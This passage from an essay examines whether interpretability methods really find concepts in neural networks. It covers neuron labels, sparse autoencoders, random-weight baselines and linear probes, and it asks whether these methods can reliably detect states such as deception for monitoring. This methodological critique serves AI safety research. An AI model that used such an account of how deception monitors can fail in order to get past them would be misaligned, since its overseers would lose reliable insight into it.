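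Experimental manipulations are often more informative. If scores change a great deal when people are told to "make yourself look good to an employer" instead of "tell the truth", the test partly measures how people present themselves. Coaching that raises scores on an intelligence test is evidence against the test's validity unless it also improves schoolwork.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how much of a test's variation reflects the trait it is meant to measure, rather than declare the test simply valid or invalid. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition does not depend on knowledge, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem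 that requires some creativity, this suggests that at least 36% of the variation reflects creativity. The share that reflects creativity would then lie between 36% and 84%, though the lower figure is tentative because the problem may also measure other things.

All these checks need a theory of what the construct should and shouldn't affect. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the set of laws linking a construct to observations and to other constructs. The same results may convince a psychologist who includes repressed hostility in "aggressiveness" that a test measures it, and convince one who means only open assault that it doesn't. The requirements that Herrmann and Levinstein set for belief in a language model amount to a small network of this kind. For "suspicion" or "deception" in a model, researchers often have little more than the everyday meaning of the word.

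A measure can become better than the judgements it was based on. People first tested thermometers against their sense of hot and cold, but trusted the thermometer more once it gave steadier melting points and simpler gas laws. A probe trained on human labels might likewise become more accurate than the labels, but it would first have to produce comparable regularities. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists themselves follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

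### Everything correlates with everything

Meehl later became much more pessimistic about his field. *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) lists ten influences that distort tests of weak psychological theories. He thought most of them were large, varied from study to study and pushed results in opposite directions by unknown amounts, which made literature reviews close to uninterpretable.

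One of the ten is what he called the "crud factor", the tendency of almost everything about people to correlate at least slightly with everything else. Income, health, schooling and taste in music, for example, really are correlated in the population, through many causes that usually have nothing to do with the theory under test. In a sample of 10,000 people, even a correlation of 0.05 is about five standard errors from zero, which is highly significant. So if the sample is large enough, a researcher whose worthless theory predicts only whether a correlation will be positive or negative should find a significant correlation in the predicted direction about half the time.

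Properties of text also correlate with one another. False statements in a dataset may be shorter than true ones, and test prompts may be tidier than real requests. Showing only that a direction correlates with falsehood therefore establishes very little. It is more useful to know whether the direction correlates much more strongly with falsehood than with length.

### The case of general intelligence

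Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman studied the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. He summarised this pattern with factor analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few underlying variables called factors. He called the factor common to all the tests g, for general intelligence, and proposed that it was a cause of people's performance.

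In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called this reification, which means treating a statistical summary as a real thing. He noted that g is equally consistent with some people being born cleverer and with some having had better food, schools and homes. He also objected on mathematical grounds that a different choice of factors can describe the same scores equally well without g.

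To see why, put the scores in a table X with a row for each person and a column for each test. Factor analysis writes this table as a product, X = FL, leaving aside the error that real data would add. F holds each person's score on each factor, and L holds the loadings, which say how strongly each factor affects each test. Now take any invertible matrix R, meaning one whose effect another matrix R⁻¹ undoes. Since RR⁻¹ changes nothing,

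X = FL = F(RR⁻¹)L = (FR)(R⁻¹L).

So FR and R⁻¹L are a different set of factor scores and loadings that reproduce X exactly.

Suppose three people take three tests. In the first description, vocabulary depends on verbal ability, arithmetic on numerical ability, and word problems on the sum of the two. The second description replaces these two abilities with "general ability", which is their average, and "tilt", which is half their difference. The matrix R that converts the first pair into the second has rows (½, ½) and (½, −½).

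| Person | Verbal | Numerical | General | Tilt | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cleo | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

In the second description, vocabulary is general plus tilt, arithmetic is general minus tilt, and word problems are twice general. Both descriptions reproduce every test score exactly, but the second includes a general ability that affects all three tests, while the first has only two special abilities. No further analysis of these nine scores could show which is right.

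Researchers can choose between the two descriptions by adding an assumption. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed choosing factors with "simple structure", so that each test depends on few factors and loadings are zero or positive. The verbal and numerical description has two zeros among its six loadings and no negative ones. The general and tilt description has one zero and a negative loading, because tilt lowers arithmetic scores. Counting zeros is not enough to identify the factors, because factors for word problems and arithmetic would also give two zeros. With those factors, however, arithmetic ability would have to lower vocabulary scores. If we also require that no loading is negative, only the verbal and numerical factors remain, though their order and units are still arbitrary.

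The psychologist John Carroll relies on this assumption in his reply to Gould, *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)* (1995), where he compares choosing factors to finding two numbers whose product is 48. There are infinitely many pairs, but a further condition can narrow them down. He also argues that factor analysts need not think of factors as things. To him, a factor is a source of variation, an abstraction like gravity or mass, and the claim that it causes anything is a hypothesis for later research. He adds that g can reappear under Thurstone's method. If people with high verbal ability also tend to have high numerical ability, a second round of analysis yields a general factor that accounts for this correlation, and Thurstone came to accept one. Carroll estimates that such a factor typically accounts for about half of the variation that a cognitive test shares with other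 tests.

Carroll is right that rotation does not make factor analysis worthless, but simple structure is an assumption about how abilities work. He points out that the method can recover a simple structure from data generated with one, which shows that it works when the assumption is true. He also concedes that a mostly verbal set of tests gives a g biased towards verbal ability, and that psychologists still disagree about whether g is one trait or a mixture. His claim that a general factor found in the data exists "in the data", however anyone interprets it, is much weaker than Spearman's.

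The derivation also applies to a neural network if the rows of X are pieces of text and the columns are neurons. In this setting, researchers usually assume that F is sparse, meaning that each piece of text involves only a few of the network's concepts. They use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for such descriptions. If the network stores its concepts sparsely, the assumption can remove most of the freedom to rotate. If it doesn't, the method still produces a sparse description, but it may not match anything the network uses.

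### Reification in interpretability

In *Reify This* (The Ideas Letter, 2026), Leif Weatherby, Tyler Shoemaker and Benjamin Recht bring Gould's charge against interpretability research. They call sparse autoencoders a modern form of factor analysis and object that researchers present the resulting features as a model's concepts. They point out that any collection of numbers has factors, even one that combines oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers. Spearman had to interpret his factor himself, but interpretability researchers often give the texts that activate a feature to a language model and ask it for a label, which the essay calls automated reification. In one example, the label for "Homer takes us on an epic journey" is "numeric values and related words".

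Interpretability researchers have some good answers. They can adopt Carroll's position, treating a label as a hypothesis and testing it on new text. The essay gives examples of bad labels but doesn't count how common they are, and a bad label may only show that the labelling model did a poor job. Researchers can also change a feature and watch the output, whereas Spearman had no way to raise someone's g and see what happened. The essay describes how Anthropic's researchers manipulated a feature they had linked to the Golden Gate Bridge, after which Claude said it was the bridge. Weatherby and his co-authors call this example cherry-picked. They may be right, in which case it is poor evidence for the labels on millions of other features, but it is still evidence about this one.

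### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Neuroscientists can go wrong before they interpret anything, by finding a pattern that isn't there. Bennett, Baird and colleagues demonstrated this in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* by scanning a dead salmon with MRI. They showed the salmon 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. They then compared the scanner's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest in each voxel, a small cube of the image.

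The team used a threshold of p < 0.001, so a voxel containing only noise has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass by chance. The team found an apparently active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

One standard correction for this limits the chance of getting any false positive in the whole scan, and another limits the expected share of false positives among the results. With either limit set at 5%, the salmon's activity disappeared, and it did not return at 25%. Bennett and colleagues also found that 74% of the relevant articles in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 used such a correction, compared with 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session.

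*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. The equivalent of a dead fish is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper reports a test on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with its weights randomized and 300 film reviews as input. Without a correction, many of the network's activations appear to correlate with whether a review is positive. A probe trained on the same random network also predicts the sentiment better than chance.

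Correcting for the number of tests deals with the weak correlations, but not with everything a probe finds, because some of what it finds is real. A random network scrambles input words such as "awful" without destroying them, so a probe can learn to recognise the scrambled versions.

The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with random copies. The p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1), where B is the number of random copies and k is the number of those copies on which the method scores at least as well as on the trained network. With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

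In a larger test of sentiment with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did. A third test used probes on a small language model, Pythia-160m, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The lists of numbers entering the first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation, and after random layers the figure fell to about 38%. It was somewhat higher after trained layers than after random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be chance.

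The trained Pythia seems to add some geographical structure, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT adds nothing, since its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers and a larger experiment might detect an effect. An above-chance probe score is still not evidence that training produced what the probe found.

### If you can use it, is it real?

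The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that scientists' best reason to believe in unobservable things is that they can use them. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he recalls asking a physicist how he changed the electric charge on a small metal ball. The physicist said he sprayed it with electrons or with positrons, their positively charged counterparts. Hacking concluded that anything you can spray is real. He argued that physicists not only produce effects with electrons but also understand them well enough to build devices that use them to investigate something else, which would be hard to explain if electrons did not exist.

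Interpretability researchers can add a direction to a model's activations and get the output they want, which seems to support their claims about what the direction represents. The main objection is that people can use something successfully while being wrong about what it is. In the early 1780s, the chemist Joseph Priestley heated a compound of lead in a gas that he took to be phlogiston, a substance supposed to escape from burning things. The gas disappeared and the compound turned into metallic lead, as he expected, but the gas was hydrogen, and phlogiston does not exist.

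Hacking could reply that Priestley was handling something real and was wrong only in his theory of it. That is a fair defence, because Hacking meant to defend belief in entities, not in everything scientists say about them. It doesn't help much with neural networks, because the dispute there is about what the numbers stand for, which is the kind of question Priestley got wrong.

Manipulation doesn't solve the rotation problem either. Suppose the three test scores were three neurons, and a researcher could raise "verbal" by adding (1, 0, 1) and "numerical" by adding (0, 1, 1). Adding (1, 1, 2) raises both at once, so "general" is just as easy to manipulate. To prefer one description, the researcher would need other evidence, such as later layers that respond to the verbal direction but not the numerical one.

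### When different methods agree

Hacking also had an argument that doesn't depend on manipulation. Biologists saw small dark bodies in blood platelets with an electron microscope and wondered whether the instrument had created them. They then found bodies in the same places with a fluorescence microscope, which works by quite different physics. Hacking argued that it would be an absurd coincidence if two unrelated processes produced the same false image. Cronbach and Meehl allow an even looser kind of agreement. No single instrument can measure both the sun and a gas in a laboratory, but physicists say both have a temperature because one well-supported theory connects the two measurements.

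Agreement between methods is good evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent. If two methods each give a false positive 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will give one only 1% of the time. If they make the same mistakes, the figure is still 10% and the second method adds no evidence. Even when independent methods agree, this doesn't show that the property they measure has been named correctly. Cronbach and Meehl imagine four tests of "compulsive rigidity" that all correlate with a psychiatrist's ratings, and they conclude only that the tests and the psychiatrist assess some common factor.

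Interpretability methods that look different often have much in common. A probe and a sparse autoencoder may use activations from the same texts, and the same language model may have labelled both the probe's training examples and the autoencoder's features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders and some methods that intervene on the network all gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. When several methods agree about a trained model, it is therefore worth running them all on a copy with random weights too. If they agree just as well there, the agreement comes from the text or from something the methods share, not from anything the model learned.

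## Naming neurons and features from the inputs that activate them

The oldest way to find out what a neuron represents is to look at the inputs that activate it most. A researcher runs thousands of pictures or passages through the network and sorts them by how strongly the neuron responds. If the top twenty pictures all show dogs, the researcher calls it a dog neuron. That name is a claim about everything the neuron responds to, but the only evidence for it is the twenty pictures that produced the strongest responses. To test the name, someone has to use it to predict the neuron's activations on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

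### Scoring a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated both steps in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). They showed GPT-4 some passages that strongly activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL, along with the neuron's activation at each token, and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and predicted the neuron's activations on other passages. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predicted ones s:

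ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron.

The score depends heavily on the test passages. Suppose a neuron responds to solemn promises of any kind, but wedding vows activate it most, so a researcher labels it "weddings". He tests the label on two more sets of wedding vows, which activate the neuron at 10 and 8, and on two unrelated passages, which both activate it at 0. Using the label, he predicts 10, 10, 0 and 0, and the correlation between his predictions and the actual activations is 0.99. He then tries a more varied set of passages.

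| Passage | Activation | Predicted from "weddings" | Predicted from "solemn promises" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple's wedding vows | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| The price of a wedding dress | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A witness swears to tell the truth | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| A president takes the oath of office | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| A scout recites the scout promise | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| A cake recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A tide table | 0 | 0 | 0 |
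| A football report | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these eight passages, "weddings" scores 0.18 and "solemn promises" scores 0.95. Squaring the correlations shows that the wrong label accounts for about 3% of the variation and the right one for 90%. The easier test could not distinguish the two labels, because both lead to the same predictions on it.

Many studies now use a simpler score. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini describes what a neuron's strongest passages have in common, then uses only that description to sort 20 other passages, 10 that activate the neuron and 10 that don't. In the model under study, only a few neurons can be active at a time, which should make each one easier to describe. One neuron, for example, responded to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story. Over 100 randomly chosen neurons, GPT-4o-mini sorted 86.6% of the passages correctly. The paper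 reports this as a 43% improvement over an ordinary model that predicts text equally well, which puts the ordinary model at about 61%. Guessing would get 50%, so the descriptions of ordinary neurons helped only a little.

### How a bad label gets a good score

Sorting passages in this way is easier than it sounds. Most silent passages have nothing to do with the label, and *Sparse Transformer* picks active passages in proportion to how strongly they activate the neuron, which favours passages like those that suggested the label. Suppose a neuron responds to both mathematics and cooking, but 8 of the 10 active test passages are mathematical. The label "mathematics" then sorts those 8 and all 10 silent passages correctly, scoring 90% even though it omits cooking.

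Something like this may explain a result in *DUNE* (2026), a paper on splitting neurons into more specific parts. A neuron in Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, had a labelling score of 0.93 even though it responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Another scored 0.79 despite responding to passages about chemistry, biology and software.

The label a researcher gives a neuron can also depend on which text they search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the sentences that most activated the same neurons in several collections of text, including Wikipedia, books and questions from Quora. A neuron's top sentences within one collection often shared an obvious theme, but the theme differed between collections. This happens partly because each collection covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences, so a neuron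 that responds to something complicated will seem to respond only to the part of it that the collection contains. Testing the label on held-out sentences from the same collection won't reveal the mistake.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested scoring formulas in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* by altering the list of inputs that counted as examples of a concept. In one check they deleted many correct examples, and in the other they added many false ones. Any sensible score should have dropped, but many common ones barely changed. This can happen when a score counts only one kind of mistake. If we count only how many of the active passages fit a label, a label as broad as "people" gets a perfect score for the promise neuron. If we count only how many of the passages that fit the label activate the neuron, "wedding vows" gets a perfect score despite missing every oath. Correlation takes account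 of both kinds of mistake, and gives "wedding vows" 0.60 on the passages in the table.

An accurate label may still describe something that hardly matters to the network. In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos criticized researchers for relying too much on intuition and appealing pictures, and urged them to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. For example, people assumed that image classifiers depend on neurons that respond selectively to one class of object. In a related experiment, Leavitt and Morcos discouraged this selectivity while training a classifier, and its accuracy on a standard set of small images improved by more than 2%, so the neurons that were easiest to name were apparently not the ones it relied on most.

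### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that store five concepts between them. "Dog" sets neuron A to 0.5 and neuron B to 0, while "apple" sets them to 1 and 0.5, so only the two values together identify a concept. Concepts can interfere with each other, because "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". If most concepts are absent from most inputs, this interference is rare, and the network may gain more from storing extra concepts than it loses.

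Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a network might have no more concepts than neurons and still store each concept as a combination of neurons. Every neuron would then look polysemantic, even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

In either case, a researcher who wants units with one meaning has to look for directions instead of neurons. The most popular tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. It takes an activation x and computes a much longer list f, in which most entries are zero. From f it produces an approximation x̂ of the original:

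f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of f says how much of that direction the activation contains. Training adjusts the weights to minimise, over many activations,

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and the sum penalises the SAE for using many entries or large ones. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions and worse reconstructions. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. Researchers then name each entry, or feature, from the texts that activate it, as they do with neurons.

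This loss rewards short descriptions, and the features that produce them may not match the concepts the network uses. Suppose a network represents "red" and "square" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE can rebuild the activation for a red square from these two features, each at strength 1, with a penalty of 2λ. If it has a "red square" feature of length 1 pointing halfway between them, it can rebuild the same activation exactly from that feature alone at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. An SAE with enough features may therefore learn "red square" even if the network never uses it as a single concept.

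The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), in which Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude called itself the bridge. The response to pictures is good evidence for the label, because the label could easily have failed on an unfamiliar kind of input.

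SAEs have also found features that researchers had reason to expect. Earlier work on InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google developed in 2014, had identified neurons that detect curves at different angles, but some angles seemed to be missing. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the model's early layers and found additional curve detectors at the missing angles. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to interpret. The new curve detectors are a better argument for SAEs than a list of plausible-sounding labels, because researchers knew about the gaps before they looked for features to fill them.

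### Would another autoencoder find the same features?

If an SAE discovers the concepts in a network, training it again should produce roughly the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. An older type of SAE, which uses the penalty shown above, was more consistent than the type that keeps only the largest entries.

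The size of an SAE also affects which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. But the larger SAE's features weren't basic units either. Another SAE, trained on the features themselves, split "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A larger SAE can therefore find concepts that a smaller one missed, but it can also turn common combinations of concepts into single features.

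SAE features can also have vague or misleading labels. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers had labelled "God", and notes that such a feature might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) finds a rule that describes 79% of randomly chosen SAE units, but only 26% pass a test on held-out data.

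An even more serious problem for the scores is that, under automated labelling, features from SAEs trained on transformers with random weights score broadly similarly to those from trained transformers. A likely reason is that the input text already has a sparse structure, which random layers largely preserve, so the features respond to real patterns in the text.

Defenders of SAEs can accept most of this. Some features in trained models clearly depend on learned computation, even if the average score is bad. Finding two different lists of features also doesn't show that either is false, just as describing a city by its streets and by its districts can give two accurate and useful descriptions. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

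I think this reply works for someone who has found a feature, tested its label and wants to use it as a detector, but not for someone who searches an SAE for signs of deception, finds none and concludes that the model has no concept of deception. Only 30% of features are shared between runs, so another run might have found it.

### The cat-and-car neuron

*Zoom In* (2020) made a standard example of polysemanticity out of neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind that article, now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this example and others like it were misread, and that most neurons can be understood without an SAE.

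After re-examining images he had seen hundreds of times, Cammarata decided that the neuron detects V shapes, like those in a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

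These examples favour the new label, since nobody who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would have predicted a response to a pool table. But they don't show that the V shape alone explains the neuron's responses. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. If a cat's face activates the neuron much more than an equally sharp V in a plain drawing, then "V shape" leaves out something about cats. A researcher could test this by writing down what response to expect under each label, then running the model on images of arrowheads, folded paper, cats seen from behind and cars seen from above.

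Cammarata explains neurons like this with an idea he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins to respond to new inputs that are related to those it already detects. In his example from a language model, a neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated.

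A clever interpreter can find a link between almost any two things, much as Adler could explain any child's case. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's idea with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. The list looks random until we learn that Italy produces all of them. The example is meant to encourage us to look harder for what the inputs have in common, but it also shows that finding a link feels satisfying whether or not the link is correct. "Things made in Italy" becomes a serious hypothesis only if somebody uses it to predict that the neuron will respond to Italian shoes and not to German sports cars, and then tests that prediction.

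Cammarata's account can pass tests of this kind. If "diy" links "iy" to "do it yourself", saved copies of the network from different points in training should show the responses appearing in that order. He says the pattern holds wherever he has looked. His other good example is a neuron in a frontier language model that responded to "pr", to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali text. The blogger thezvi quotes this example at length in a review of the debate. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both contained "pr" words. He had no control over what the decoding would produce, so this is much stronger evidence than a resemblance he noticed himself.

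He also blames InceptionV1's design for some of its hard-to-interpret neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99–100% of them are when the network has later architectural improvements and the same size and training data. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds of car. Under superposition, we would instead expect each neuron in a smaller network to respond to more unrelated things.

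### What counts as one job

A neuron in a modern language model can have a positive or a negative activation, which Cammarata calls its two poles. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. By comparison, the 2023 OpenAI project found that only about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

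These percentages don't measure the same thing, as thezvi points out. The models and the standards both differ. Cammarata has also gone back to GPT-2 XL, and Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. Sampling error would shift that figure by only about four percentage points either way, but the criterion has still changed. The earlier project measured how well an explanation predicted activations, while a person or an AI tool can judge that a neuron has "one main meaning" without predicting anything.

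Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's criterion for a neuron having a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Cammarata concedes much of this. The percentages depend on how many weak activations the auditor includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. He thinks the exact number matters little and the reason different things share a neuron matters more. In an extract that Hyperdimensional quotes, he calls monosemanticity "almost the wrong question" because he now thinks of a neuron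 more as a gate that lets some information through than as a detector.

The offshoots matter a great deal for claims about internal states, though he may be right about what matters for understanding how networks learn. Suppose that a neuron responds mainly to deception, with offshoots for surprise parties, poker and stage magic. The neuron would count as clean because these are all related, but a monitor that treated its activation as a sign that the model was lying would raise false alarms whenever a user asked for help with a card trick.

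Nanda also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does can give us a complete picture of it. Hindustan Times explains his worry with a deliberately absurd case, in which a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it activates together with a neuron for socks. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* describes a milder version in SAEs. A language model found nothing in common between two units, but the tokens that activated both formed a clear concept, which someone who read only the two labels would have missed.

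Another reply is that Cammarata could be right about neurons while superposition exists elsewhere. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects to find it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Her argument relies partly on small artificial models. If she is right, neurons without superposition would not make it easier to interpret a direction in the residual stream, where researchers often look for states such as suspicion or deception.

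### The companion paper

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and two others. They studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their results don't directly confirm the 90% estimate. They also define a neuron's job by which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, rather than by whether the texts that activate it are similar. They group these patterns into "modes". Most neurons have either a single mode or one that matters far more than the others, though they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

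The companion tests descriptions by prediction, which the essay's estimate did not do. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a description of it, and another model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text. The second model was right 95% of the time. This is a good result, but random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron activates on 1 passage in 1,000, and a model using the description misclassifies 5% of both active and inactive passages, then among 100,000 passages it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 active ones and wrongly flag 4,995 others. Fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

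In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues ablated the neuron, which made the model worse at predicting text, then replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The measure improves on correlation by giving more weight to errors in activations that the model depends on. The agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. Such passages are evidence that a description covers something the neuron responds to, but not that it covers everything. Someone who thought the promise neuron was about weddings could still activate it strongly by writing a wedding vow.

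Most of these results concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues justify this focus by showing that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised sub-networks raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which supports Cammarata's view that larger models are tidier, but the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Even the largest Gemma 3 model needed more than a fifth of its neurons, so researchers can't assume they can ignore nine in ten activations in every model.

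Research at Anthropic on how neurons affect the output provides some independent support. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to a prompt about a password cracker and to another about the author of a Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, which is the first word of both answers (John the Ripper and John the Evangelist). An automated description based on the inputs doesn't mention John.

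Shone and Dunlap estimate that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This suggests that top-activating inputs have made some neurons look less coherent than they are. It doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another without ever contributing both at once.

### A blind test

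Goodfire's critics and defenders disagree mainly about whether "one main job" is a demanding standard. They could test this by mixing fake neurons in with real ones. The organisers would make each fake by combining the passages that activate two neurons that everyone agrees have clear and unrelated jobs, such as chess and rainfall. The auditors would receive the shuffled lists of passages, without knowing which were fake, and decide whether each one showed one main job.

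Nanda's objection would be much weaker if the auditors found one job in 90% of the real neurons and only 10% of the fakes. If they also found one in 80% of the fakes, the estimate would mostly measure their ingenuity. The organisers would have to choose the real neurons at random from every layer and announce beforehand the threshold below which the auditors may ignore an activation.

The descriptions need a separate test, since an auditor might correctly see that a neuron has a single function and still describe it wrongly. One group would write a description of each neuron of at most, say, twenty words. Another group would use the descriptions to predict activations on text from a different source, including weak activations and near misses, such as the price of a wedding dress for a neuron labelled "weddings". As controls, the test should include some descriptions taken from other neurons,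 and some units that are random directions or neurons from a network with random weights. Tigges and colleagues already use random directions as a baseline in their analysis of what neurons compute. If descriptions of real neurons predict no better than these controls, their accuracy comes from the text or the scoring, and the case for reading a network neuron by neuron is much weaker than the essay claims.

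## Training probes to decode information from activations

In probing, researchers choose a property, such as whether a statement is true, and look for it anywhere in the activation, whereas in labelling they choose a neuron or feature and look for the property it responds to. A probe can therefore detect a property that no single neuron represents. But a probe learns whatever predicts the labels on its training examples, which may not be the property the researchers had in mind.

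### A probe with two inputs

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its weight. The function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, which researchers read as the probability that the label applies.

Suppose activations had only two entries, and "Penguins are birds" produced (1, 2) while "Penguins are fish" produced (−1, −2). The simplest way to choose w, which comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. The difference is (2, 4), which we can scale down to w = (1, 2), with b = 0. The true statement then scores 1×1 + 2×2 = 5, so p = 0.993, and the false one scores −5, so p = 0.007. If "Sharks are fish" produces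 (0.8, 1.5), it scores 3.8, so the probe correctly classifies it as true, with p = 0.98. More often, researchers use logistic regression, which adjusts w and b step by step to make the correct labels more probable.

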